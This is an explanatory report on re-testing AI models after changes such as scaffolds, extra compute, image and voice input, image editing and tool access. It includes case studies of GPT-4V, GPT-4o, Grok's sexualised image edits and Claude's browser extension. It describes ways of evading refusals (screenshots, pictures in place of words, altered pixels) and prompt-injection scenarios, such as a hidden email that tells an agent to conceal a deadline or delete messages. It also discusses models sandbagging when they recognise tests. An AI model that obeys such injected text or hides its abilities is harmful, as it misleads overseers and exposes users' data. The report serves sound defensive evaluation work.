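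The tasks and models differed, which may explain part of the disagreement. Starace had also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so the planning stage may have done work that the models would otherwise have done themselves. ReAct had different web tools from the other two scaffolds, so some of the 28 points may be due to the tools.

Gundlach and colleagues found, across 18 models, that the same scaffold could improve one model and make another worse. The largest effects were on cost. In the strongest cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy as a general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the cost. *AgentSynth* (2025) found that a scaffold with planning and self-checking roughly doubled two weaker models' success on the easiest computer tasks, but the hardest tasks remained difficult. M's developer therefore cannot use results from another model or from easier tasks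 to determine how much a scaffold adds to M, and has to test M on tasks close to the threshold.

### What inference compute adds

McFadyen and colleagues, who found that extra inference compute helps on only some tests, measured these average gains:

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
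| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | About 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains in the first two rows varied widely between models. The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro is weak evidence that compute doesn't help with software, because the usual limit was already high and the researchers less than doubled it.

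Newer models tend to benefit more from a higher token limit. For current frontier models, according to AISI, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the time horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about two hours to 14. A limit that was high enough for last year's model may therefore be too low for this year's.

Testers can check whether a score has levelled off by looking at the gain from the last doubling of the budget. Suppose M solves 40% of the exercises with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million. McFadyen and colleagues divide the gain by log₁₀ 2, about 0.3, to get the points added per tenfold increase in tokens, which for M is about 10. They treat a rate below 1 as a sign that the score has nearly levelled off, so M's 43% is a lower bound. In its cybersecurity tests, AISI found that each doubling of tokens added roughly the same number of points. If that held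 for M, raising the limit from 10 million to 80 million would add about nine points. This estimate can justify a longer test but cannot replace one, since the curve may flatten.

METR (2026), a review of ways to measure agents, considers a single score at a fixed budget adequate only if scores stop rising early as the budget grows. Another option is to report how much an agent must spend to reach a given score. This would reveal a scaffold that left M's best score unchanged but made a dangerous result 100 times cheaper, so that many more people could afford it.

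### How quickly a safety margin can run out

A developer that knows the compute-equivalent gain from a change can compare it with the model's safety margin. As an illustration, suppose M would reach the cyber threshold if its developer had trained it with four times as much compute, so its margin is a factor of 4. (A fourfold increase also triggered a new assessment under Anthropic's former policy.) The developer then adds tools with a gain of 2 and a scaffold with a gain of 2.5. Each gain is smaller than the margin, but if they multiply, the total is 5 and M crosses the threshold.

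Elicitation also improves while the model is in use. If it improves threefold a year, a margin *m* lasts 12 × log *m* / log 3 months. A margin of 4 would last about 15 months. A one-off doubling, such as the gain from the tools, would cut that margin to 2, which would last about 8 months.

| What the developer adds | Total gain | Remaining margin | Time until it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 4 | 15 months |
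| Tools | 2 | 2 | 8 months |
| Tools and scaffold, if they help in exactly the same way | 2.5 | 1.6 | 5 months |
| Tools and scaffold, if the gains add | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6 weeks |
| Tools and scaffold, if the gains multiply | 5 | None | Already over the threshold |

The gains from two changes multiply only if each change helps by the same factor with or without the other. Often the gains overlap instead. A browser lets M look up a command that a good scaffold would have let it discover by trial and error, so on that exercise having both is little better than having one. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combined gains fall well short of the product of the individual gains, but had too little data to confirm it. In one study they describe, researchers added six improvements, one after another, to a coding model called AlphaCode. Its success rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2% overall, but three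 of the six additions slightly lowered it.

Two changes together can also add more ability than the sum of their separate gains. A browser is of limited use if the model can open only one page, but much more useful if a scaffold lets the model follow links for an hour. M's developer should therefore test M with neither change, with each one alone, and with both. If there is time for only one new test, the developer should test M with both changes, because customers will use that version.

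The assumed threefold rate is even less certain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given ability fell about threefold a year. It estimates more recent progress, including post-training, at 16-fold to 60-fold a year. At 16-fold a year, M's original margin would last six months. But these estimates compare newly trained models, and people may improve their use of one fixed model much more slowly.

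The starting margin is uncertain too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives time horizons for a 50% success rate as well as the 80% that AISI uses. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated the 50% time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of the range is more than twice the estimate, so if M's developer measured its margin in time horizons with the same uncertainty, a margin that appeared to be 4 might be less than 2.

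One precaution is to set the pass mark low. According to Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and considered a threshold reached if the model passed half the tasks. This leaves room for measurement error and later improvements, but sometimes requires safeguards for a model that does not yet need them.

### Tests that are too easy, or that the model recognises

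A model that already scores nearly full marks has little room to improve, so a before-and-after comparison will show almost no gain. The longest task in AISI's suite of narrow cybersecurity tests would take a person 12 hours, and the strongest models of spring 2026 solved nearly all of the longest tasks. AISI says that without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit lets AISI rank the models, but it also prevents the tests from showing the most they can do. Replying to a critical essay, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a METR researcher also accepted that the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was too long for METR's tests to measure accurately.

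A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and could deliberately do badly. The Frontier Model Forum warned in 2025 that developers might increasingly have to consider abilities that undermine tests. Comparing versions is especially difficult when the new feature makes the test easier to recognise. If M's browser can open only a dozen imitation websites, M may detect that the setting is artificial, a clue the text-only version didn't have. The developer might then find no gain because M underperformed. Fine-tuning M on similar exercises before the test would make it harder for M to hide an ability.

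A model can also score lower because it doesn't recognise that it is being tested. METR noticed that GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering further help to a user who did not exist. METR thought the model might not have understood that it was working alone, and that getting no replies might have affected its performance.

### Scores that exaggerate practical ability

A lower bound on a model's test score can still overstate what the model can do in practice. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four software maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by AI. After METR adjusted for how often the maintainers rejected good human work, the maintainers' approval rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the models' scores on automated tests. If a scaffold helps M pass automated tests, the rise in score may therefore overstate how much more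 useful M has become.

Feedback can exaggerate ability in a similar way. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam. Scores rose by 25.2 points when the models learned after each attempt whether they were right, but by only 9.3 points when they did not. The more realistic figure depends on the threat. An attacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked, while someone trying to produce a pathogen may wait weeks for an unclear result.

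### Outsiders who get more out of the model

A developer has a few weeks and a limited number of testers to find out what a model can do, while users can keep trying for as long as it remains available. AISI adjusts its elicitation to the skill, knowledge and computing resources of the attackers it has in mind. This is a sensible way to decide how much effort is enough, but the amount needed changes as prices fall. An attack that was too expensive at launch may be affordable a year later, and a specialised scaffold may reduce its cost further.

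Outsiders can also use newer models to improve an old one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models built scaffolds for tests of whether a model can work out what others know or believe. On one platform, scaffolds built by a stronger model raised the old model's scores by 0.31, compared with 0.17 for scaffolds it built itself. The best scaffolds corrected many of the same easy mistakes but different hard ones, and together they corrected 97% of the original errors.

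When M's developer releases a stronger model, it should use that model to build new scaffolds for M, then repeat the tests most relevant to M's safety margin.

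## Testing new inputs and outputs: images, voice and image editing

Adding images or sound to a model usually does more to open gaps in its safeguards than to raise its scores on dangerous tasks. It also makes some new harms possible, such as naming a stranger from a photograph.

### Why refusals learned from text may not carry over

In refusal training, a developer shows a model many harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. If every example is text, the model learns to decline certain wordings and, to some extent, the ideas behind them. When a request includes a picture, software cuts the picture into patches and converts each patch into numbers, which the model processes alongside the words. A photograph of a knife and the word "kill" can produce quite different numbers, so a model may correctly interpret a harmful request that includes the photograph but fail to refuse it.

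An attacker can split a request between words and a picture, or type the whole request and upload a screenshot of it. A more technical method is to adjust the pixels of an ordinary photograph, by amounts too small to notice, until the model complies.

Sound creates a similar gap. Older voice assistants turned speech into text, sent the text to a model and read out the reply, so a text filter could check both sides of the conversation. GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in May 2024, handles text, sound and images in a single neural network, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). Its spoken conversations have no transcript to filter unless the developer produces one separately. The model answers speech in 320 milliseconds on average, which leaves little time to check a reply before the user hears it.

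### Which tests each change needs

| Change | What can go wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| **Image input** | A picture carries a request past the text safeguards | Repeat the text refusal tests as screenshots, and with key words replaced by pictures |
| **Image input** | The model names a stranger, or guesses their race or where they are | Show it public figures and volunteers, then count refusals and correct answers |
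| **Voice input** | The model answers a spoken request that it would refuse in writing, or identifies the speaker | Play the refusal tests aloud in different accents and with background noise; ask who is speaking |
| **Voice output** | The model imitates a real person | Ask for imitations, and compare the voice with the approved ones throughout long conversations |
| **Image generation** | Users make convincing false documents or pictures of events | Request such images, and check whether their AI labels survive a screenshot |
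| **Image editing** | Users make sexual images of real people | Try to undress photographs of consenting adults, using indirect wording and a series of small edits |

Developers should run these tests in every product that offers the feature, because an app and a website may use different filters. They should also count how often the model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refused every photograph of a person would pass most of the tests but be of little use.

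Testing whether a system will produce sexual images of children requires a different method, because a system that failed the test would produce an illegal image. Developers can instead test earlier stages, for example by checking whether the system detects that a photograph shows a child and blocks the edit before generating anything.

### GPT-4's image input

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022 and released it in March 2023. The model could already read images, but the public could use only text. OpenAI tested image input with selected users for about six months, then made it widely available on 25 September. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), published the same day, reports the results of those tests.

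One trial was with Be My Eyes, which makes software for blind and partially sighted people. The trial began with nearly 200 testers, who photographed their surroundings and received descriptions. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting 25,000 descriptions a day. One tester said the model had "very confidently" described a menu item that did not exist. Be My Eyes warned users not to rely on the tool for reading prescriptions, checking for allergens or crossing the street.

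OpenAI adapted existing tests to check whether the model's refusals carried over to images. It turned known text jailbreaks into screenshots and replaced up to two words in other harmful requests with pictures. The model refused harmful plain-text requests as reliably as the text-only version did, but OpenAI still added image examples to its refusal training. Afterwards, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice and every request for an unfounded judgement about a person, such as guessing someone's personality from a photograph.

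OpenAI also added software that extracts any writing from an image and passes it to the existing text filter. With this software, the system refused every request in a set of screenshots, meeting the company's target of refusing them all.

OpenAI replaced words with pictures to create both training examples and tests, so the model's 97.2% refusal rate may partly reflect training on the same format. The result is weaker evidence about requests that combine words and pictures in other ways. Even at that rate, a person who tried 100 requests like those in the test would get about three answers.

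To test whether the model would identify people, OpenAI used photographs of celebrities, members of Congress and its own employees. It trained the model to refuse these requests more than 98% of the time and reduced its rate of correct identifications to 0%. This was a drawback for blind users, many of whom wanted to know what the people around them looked like. OpenAI said it was working on a way for Be My Eyes to describe faces without naming anyone.

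OpenAI did much less to find out whether images made the model more dangerous. For weapons and self-replication, it relied on GPT-4's earlier assessment because it judged that image input "does not meaningfully alter the capabilities for these categories". Outside experts found that the model could interpret specialised diagrams from scientific papers. It also gave instructions for making a synthetic opioid, but they contained errors, which made OpenAI's judgement reasonable in 2023. With a more accurate model, an assessor would need to repeat the weapons tests with diagrams and photographs included.

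The released model still had known faults. For example, it sometimes praised a lesser-known hate group when shown the group's symbol instead of its name. OpenAI expected wide use to reveal more weaknesses. Within weeks, users showed that instructions hidden in a picture could redirect the model, a form of prompt injection.

### GPT-4o's voice

OpenAI demonstrated spoken conversation with GPT-4o in May 2024, gave it to a small group of paying users in July and released it more widely in September. For many of the safety tests, the company used software to read its existing written tests aloud. This is an easy way to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests when they are spoken, but results from a clear synthetic voice are weak evidence of how it responds to people who mumble, shout or speak over traffic.

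Testers also found that in rare cases GPT-4o imitated the user's voice without being asked, a fault that no written test could have revealed. Training the model to refuse requests for imitation would not have prevented this. OpenAI limited the model to a few preset voices recorded by actors and added a classifier that checks the output and stops the conversation if the voice changes. It also trained the model not to identify people from their voices.

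Approved voices can also cause problems. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew one called Sky after the actor Scarlett Johansson complained that it resembled hers. OpenAI said that a different actor had recorded the voice and that the company had not intended a resemblance. The classifier would not have caught this, because it compares the output with the approved voice, and Sky was approved.

At the time, OpenAI's own rules let it deploy a model only if the model scored "medium" or below for severe risks with safeguards in place, but a model could meet that standard and still be good at impersonating people.

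### GPT-4o's image generation

GPT-4o's image generation took longer to reach the public. OpenAI released it more than ten months after first demonstrating it, according to Willison's *Introducing 4o image generation*. Until then, ChatGPT had sent written descriptions to a separate image model, DALL·E 3. GPT-4o could take a photograph and transform it. When Willison uploaded a selfie and asked the model to add a bear, the resulting picture was still clearly of him.

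OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), published on the day of the release, 25 March 2025, acknowledged that the new abilities brought new risks. OpenAI had tested the system with outside experts, automated attacks and realistic requests, and had counted both unsafe images and unnecessary refusals. Scrapbox's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*, a set of unofficial notes in Japanese, lists several layers of protection. The chat model can refuse a request, one filter can block the prompt, and another can block the finished image. The filter on finished images is especially useful for image editing because it does not depend on how the user worded the request.

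OpenAI also relaxed its rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings native image generation to ChatGPT* reported that the new system had fewer content restrictions, and the Scrapbox notes say it allowed pictures of public figures, with safeguards. OpenAI let public figures opt out and said it did not want to decide who was important enough to deserve a block. This is a reasonable concern, but an opt-out protects only people who know about it. Because OpenAI loosened a safeguard while also making the model better at realistic pictures, results from DALL·E 3 were of little use as evidence of the new system's safety.

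Within a week, users were making convincing fake restaurant receipts. OpenAI pointed out that its images carry metadata identifying them as AI-generated, but taking a screenshot removes the metadata. Koever (2026) notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that OpenAI and Google block requests to show a person naked or in a sexual act, but that users can get around the blocks.

### Grok's image editing

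Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which at the time also owned the social network X. In late December 2025, xAI added a photo-editing feature to Grok. Users could ask Grok's account on X to change a picture of a real person without that person's consent, and the account would post the result publicly. Users began asking it to remove the clothes of women and children, or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses.

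Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine, according to the *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find the women in 525,000 of these images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million, or 41%, were sexualised images of women.

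The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period, 29 December to 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. From this it estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok had made were sexualised. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reports that an OpenAI model sorted the images and researchers checked every image of a child by hand.

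The group's estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 images in the sample. Because that count is small, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes about age would add to the uncertainty, although the manual check should have removed the worst of them.

A third analysis, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), appeared on 5 January, before the other two. It examined more than 20,000 images and 50,000 requests, and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of the images and people who appeared to be 18 or younger in 2%. The 2% figure includes children in ordinary clothes, so it is consistent with the Center's rate of 0.5%.

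| Analysis | What it counted | Share of images | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 3 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of children | 0.5% | 23,000 |
| AI Forensics | People in minimal clothing | 53% | None given |

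None of these figures is a count of victims. The Center included anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would cover Musk's picture of himself, and a finished image does not show whether the person in it agreed. But the scale is not in serious doubt, because the analyses used different methods and all found sexualised or scantily dressed people in a very large share of the images.

### The restrictions and the companies' replies

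X and xAI restricted the feature in stages. On 8 January X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images but did not stop those users from making the same kinds of images. The following week X said nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X applied this rule to altered photographs worldwide, but to newly generated images only where the law forbids them.

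Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

X was also slow to remove the images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Some images remained available through their direct web addresses after X removed the posts.

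The first response was a post from the chatbot's own account, which said "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). It is unclear whether a person at xAI wrote it. X said it would treat anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content as if they had uploaded it. It later said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. X and xAI did not answer questions from the *New York Times*.

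Punishing users is a weak safeguard against this harm, because other people may have seen and copied the picture by the time a company suspends the account.

### What the companies knew before release

OpenAI ran trials of GPT-4's image input for six months before releasing it, and published figures on how often the model refused requests. It released GPT-4o's image generation ten months after demonstrating it, and published the addendum the same day. xAI does not appear to have published a comparable assessment before launching Grok's editing feature, so outsiders could not check any tests it may have run privately.

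A developer adding a feature that transforms users' photographs in December 2025 could have predicted that people would use it to undress women, because the risk was well known. Conger and colleagues cite research on Mr. Deepfakes, a website that at its peak in 2023 hosted 43,000 sexual videos depicting 3,800 people. OpenAI had described the risks of transforming users' photographs nine months before Grok gained the ability to do so.

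*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically refused to generate nude images but would put people in revealing clothes. If xAI had run a conventional test that counted only nudity as a failure, the feature could have passed. Testers need to decide what counts as harm by considering how the person in the photograph would see the result. A bikini picture that is harmless on a holiday website can be degrading when a stranger makes it from a school photograph.

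Testing the model in isolation would also have missed the effect of releasing the feature on X. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the *New York Times* that earlier nudifying tools had never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. Public posting let users copy one another's requests and exposed victims to a large audience. An assessor should therefore ask who can see an output and how many a user can make in an hour. xAI could have kept the results private at first and limited the number of edits, with little effect on people who had ordinary uses for the feature.

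### Investigations and blocks

Britain, India, Malaysia, France and the United States opened investigations. Fortune (2026) reported that Malaysia's communications regulator would summon a representative of X and that Brazilian legislator Erika Hilton had asked prosecutors and the data protection authority to act. SpaceDaily carried a news agency report that several countries had banned Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first to do so, and both later lifted their blocks.

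Ofcom, the British regulator, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom was still publishing updates on the investigation in October, nine months after opening it (Ofcom, 2026).

Authorities in the EU opened cases under two existing laws, the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act, as Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* describes. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that the act's rules should have helped prevent the scandal. She asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or better enforcement of its existing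 laws.

The EU fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act in late 2025, after a two-year investigation (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Regulators objected to X's blue checkmarks as deceptive, and the fine was not related to Grok's images. X is challenging the fine in court with US government support.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

European legislators also wrote a new rule banning "nudification" apps, which make people in photographs appear naked. After the Grok scandal, members of the European Parliament pushed to add the ban to a package of amendments that the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act. Negotiators agreed on the ban in May 2026. The amendments came into force on 27 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

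The AI Act prohibits AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that make child sexual abuse material. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a company that supplies such a system breaks the law if the system is intended for this purpose, or if the forbidden output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company lacks adequate safeguards. An organisation that uses an AI system breaks the law only if it does so to make such material.

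The second condition applies to general chatbots and image generators as well as specialised apps, and it can cover a feature added after launch. The system's "user-facing functionalities", which would include an edit button, are among the things that can make the output foreseeable. Before adding such a button, a developer needs to check whether ordinary users could repeatedly obtain forbidden images. The developer also has to correct misuse that it observes or people report, so a single test before release is not enough.

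Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such material. They can include refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and systems for detecting abuse. A company will need test results to show that its safeguards meet this standard. But the regulation sets no maximum failure rate, and the Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

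The ban would not cover many of the images that prompted it. The regulation excludes from the ban realistic, partly nude pictures "where intimate parts are not revealed" and which show no sexually explicit activity. An ordinary picture of an adult in a bikini or leotard would usually be lawful under this rule, even if the person shown found it humiliating, though a picture showing exposed buttocks could be illegal. A developer that tested only for banned images would risk repeating much of what happened with Grok.

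National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' apps but still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular specialised nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on the day the ban began. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, including over six million from the EU. The ban is likely to affect large companies, which have European offices and revenue to lose, more than anonymous websites.

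## Testing tool access: web browsing, email, files and plug-ins

When a developer connects a model to the web or a mailbox, strangers can write some of what the model reads and hide instructions in it. The user is the victim of this attack, called prompt injection, whereas in most tests of image and voice features the user is trying to misuse the model. Ordinary refusal training gives little protection against prompt injection because the hidden instruction may ask for something that looks harmless, such as forwarding an email.

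### Why models follow strangers' instructions

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of a web page as one long sequence of tokens. Developers label these parts and train the model to give the user's words more authority than the page's, but the model can still act on any sentence in the sequence.

A model that never followed instructions in documents would be less useful. For example, someone who asks it to work through a to-do list wants it to do the tasks on it. The model therefore has to judge which instructions its user would endorse, and an attacker can write a message that looks like one of those instructions.

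Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, without choosing a particular victim, and affect every vulnerable assistant that summarises it.

### Three conditions for harm

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three things that together let an attacker steal a user's data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally.

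An assistant can also do damage without sending anything out, for example by deleting files or making a payment. For re-evaluation, the last condition is therefore better defined as a way to send data out or to act. Private data should likewise include anything valuable that the model can reach, such as a digital wallet.

The table applies the three conditions to features that a developer might add to Model M.

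| Feature | Untrusted content | Private data | A way to send data or act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Web browsing** | Yes | No | Yes: the address M requests can contain data |
| **Reading files** | If other people wrote or shared them | Yes | No |
| **Reading email** | Yes: anyone can write to the user | Yes | No |
| **Sending email** | No | No | Yes |
| **Showing online images in replies** | Possibly, if M reads the images | No | Yes: loading an image contacts the server that holds it |

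Suppose one team reviews browsing and finds that the model has no private data to leak. Another team reviews file access with the browser switched off and finds that the model has nowhere to send a file. Both reviews are correct, but a user who switches on both features has an assistant that can read private files, read untrusted web pages and send data out. A hostile page could contain instructions to open a tax return and include its contents in the next web address the model requests.

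Reading email already meets two of the conditions, so a change as minor as showing online images can meet the rest. Features used at different times can also combine if M's memory carries a planted instruction from one session to another.

Ten optional connections can form 45 pairs and more than a thousand combinations in all. The developer can't test every combination, but it can record which of the three conditions each connection meets and concentrate on the combinations that together meet all three.

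### How testers measure resistance

A test scenario consists of a harmless task, a place where an attacker could plausibly insert text, an action the attacker wants the model to take, and a rule for deciding whether the attack succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios from a public competition. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the competition with several AI developers and with government AI institutes in Britain and the United States.

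In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains a hidden instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The attack succeeds only if the assistant does this and its reply gives the user no sign of it. Most of the scenarios have a similar requirement, because users tend to look at an agent's final answer rather than its record of actions.

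The competition's 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. Some attack methods worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies.

These rates depend on how the organisers counted. Participants could see the agent's reply to an attack before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those submitted. Participants also knew more than real attackers usually would, since they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. But they could not adapt to the agent's reply within a conversation.

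An assessor also needs to know whether the attacks were fixed or adaptive. A developer can train its model to resist a fixed list of attacks without making it resistant to new ones. An adaptive attacker, either a person or a program, revises an attack after it fails. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks easily defeated defences with reported attack success rates of 0%.

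As with image refusals, testers should also measure how much safeguards disrupt normal use. Even a small rate of false alarms matters if attacks are rare. Suppose one page in 10,000 is hostile, and a filter catches every hostile page but also flags 0.5% of harmless ones. It will produce about 50 false alarms for each real attack, and users may learn to ignore its warnings.

### What a 1% success rate means

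If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a success rate of 1% and 100 hostile pages, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Cutting the success rate to 0.1% reduces the chance to about 10% for 100 pages, but it is still about 63% for 1,000 pages.

Repeated attacks are not usually independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for strong attacks on that model: 4.7% succeeded at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, 38% would have succeeded within ten and 99% within 100. Some scenarios are probably much harder to attack than others, so further attempts on the hard ones achieve little.

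Most pages are not hostile, so an individual user faces a much lower risk than these figures suggest. But suppose a million people each have an assistant read 100 pages a day, one page in 10,000 is hostile, and 1% of attacks succeed. Attackers would then succeed about 100 times a day. A developer has to consider this total as well as the risk to each user.

### Anthropic's browser extension

In August 2025 Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers an extension that let Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms in the Chrome browser. The company tested Claude against attacks in 123 test cases based on 29 scenarios, and let it act without asking for approval. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security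 reasons, and Claude deleted them.

The pilot had limits that did not depend on Claude recognising an attack. Users chose which sites Claude could access, Anthropic blocked financial sites, and Claude normally asked before making a purchase or sharing personal data. Even so, Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that it could be wise to let such an agent act alone without completely reliable protection.

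In November 2025 Anthropic offered the extension to everyone on its Max plan and published results from an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment:

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The older model with improved safeguards was more resistant than the newer one without them. Most of the progress therefore came from the software around the model, especially classifiers that scan incoming content for hidden instructions. An assessor who tested only the model would have missed this progress, and would also miss the loss of protection if a later update weakened the classifiers.

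Anthropic released the extension to all paying users in 2026. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the company's original test succeeded against its newest models, even without the extra safeguards. Anthropic stopped using that test and commissioned stronger attacks from professional testers. These succeeded 16.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025. Attacks in the earlier test had succeeded 1.4% of the time against roughly the same configuration. The fall in the success rate from 23.6% to 11.2% and then to 1.4% is therefore a poor guide to how much safer users had become.

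On the new test, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 3.8% of cases without additional safeguards, and in none with them. For Claude Fable 5, the rate with safeguards was 0.3%.

The general release also relaxed a limit, so by default Claude now acts without asking if a classifier rates the action as safe and in line with the user's request. If Model M's developer made the same change, it could no longer claim in its safety case that a person approves every action. It would need evidence that the classifier stops the actions a careful person would have rejected.

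### Results from 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published results for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in several kinds of product. The figures below are the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting.

| Test | Fable 5.1, no added safeguards | Fable 5.1, with safeguards | Opus 5, no added safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 2.64% | 0% | 2.09% | 0% |
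| Controlling a computer screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 90.93% | 18.21% |

The browsing result is encouraging, but it comes from 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. At 95% confidence, an attack could still succeed in as many as 2.7% of similar scenarios. The testers also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer ones.

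For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios that it used for the evaluation, and allowed 200 attempts at each. Anthropic considers the stronger version a stress test, since real attackers can rarely practise this way. The results show how much a low success rate can depend on the attacker, but they don't measure the risk of an ordinary coding session.

Most of the successful coding attacks on Fable 5.1 reached an older model. When a classifier detects possible misuse in cybersecurity, Anthropic passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests, and 9.77% of the attacks on it succeeded. None succeeded in the 369 cases that Fable 5.1 answered itself. However, the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8, so this result doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have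 resisted them.

A safeguard against one danger had thus left users more exposed to another. A developer that adds or changes such a filter after launch should repeat its prompt injection tests on the whole product, including any model that answers in place of the main one.

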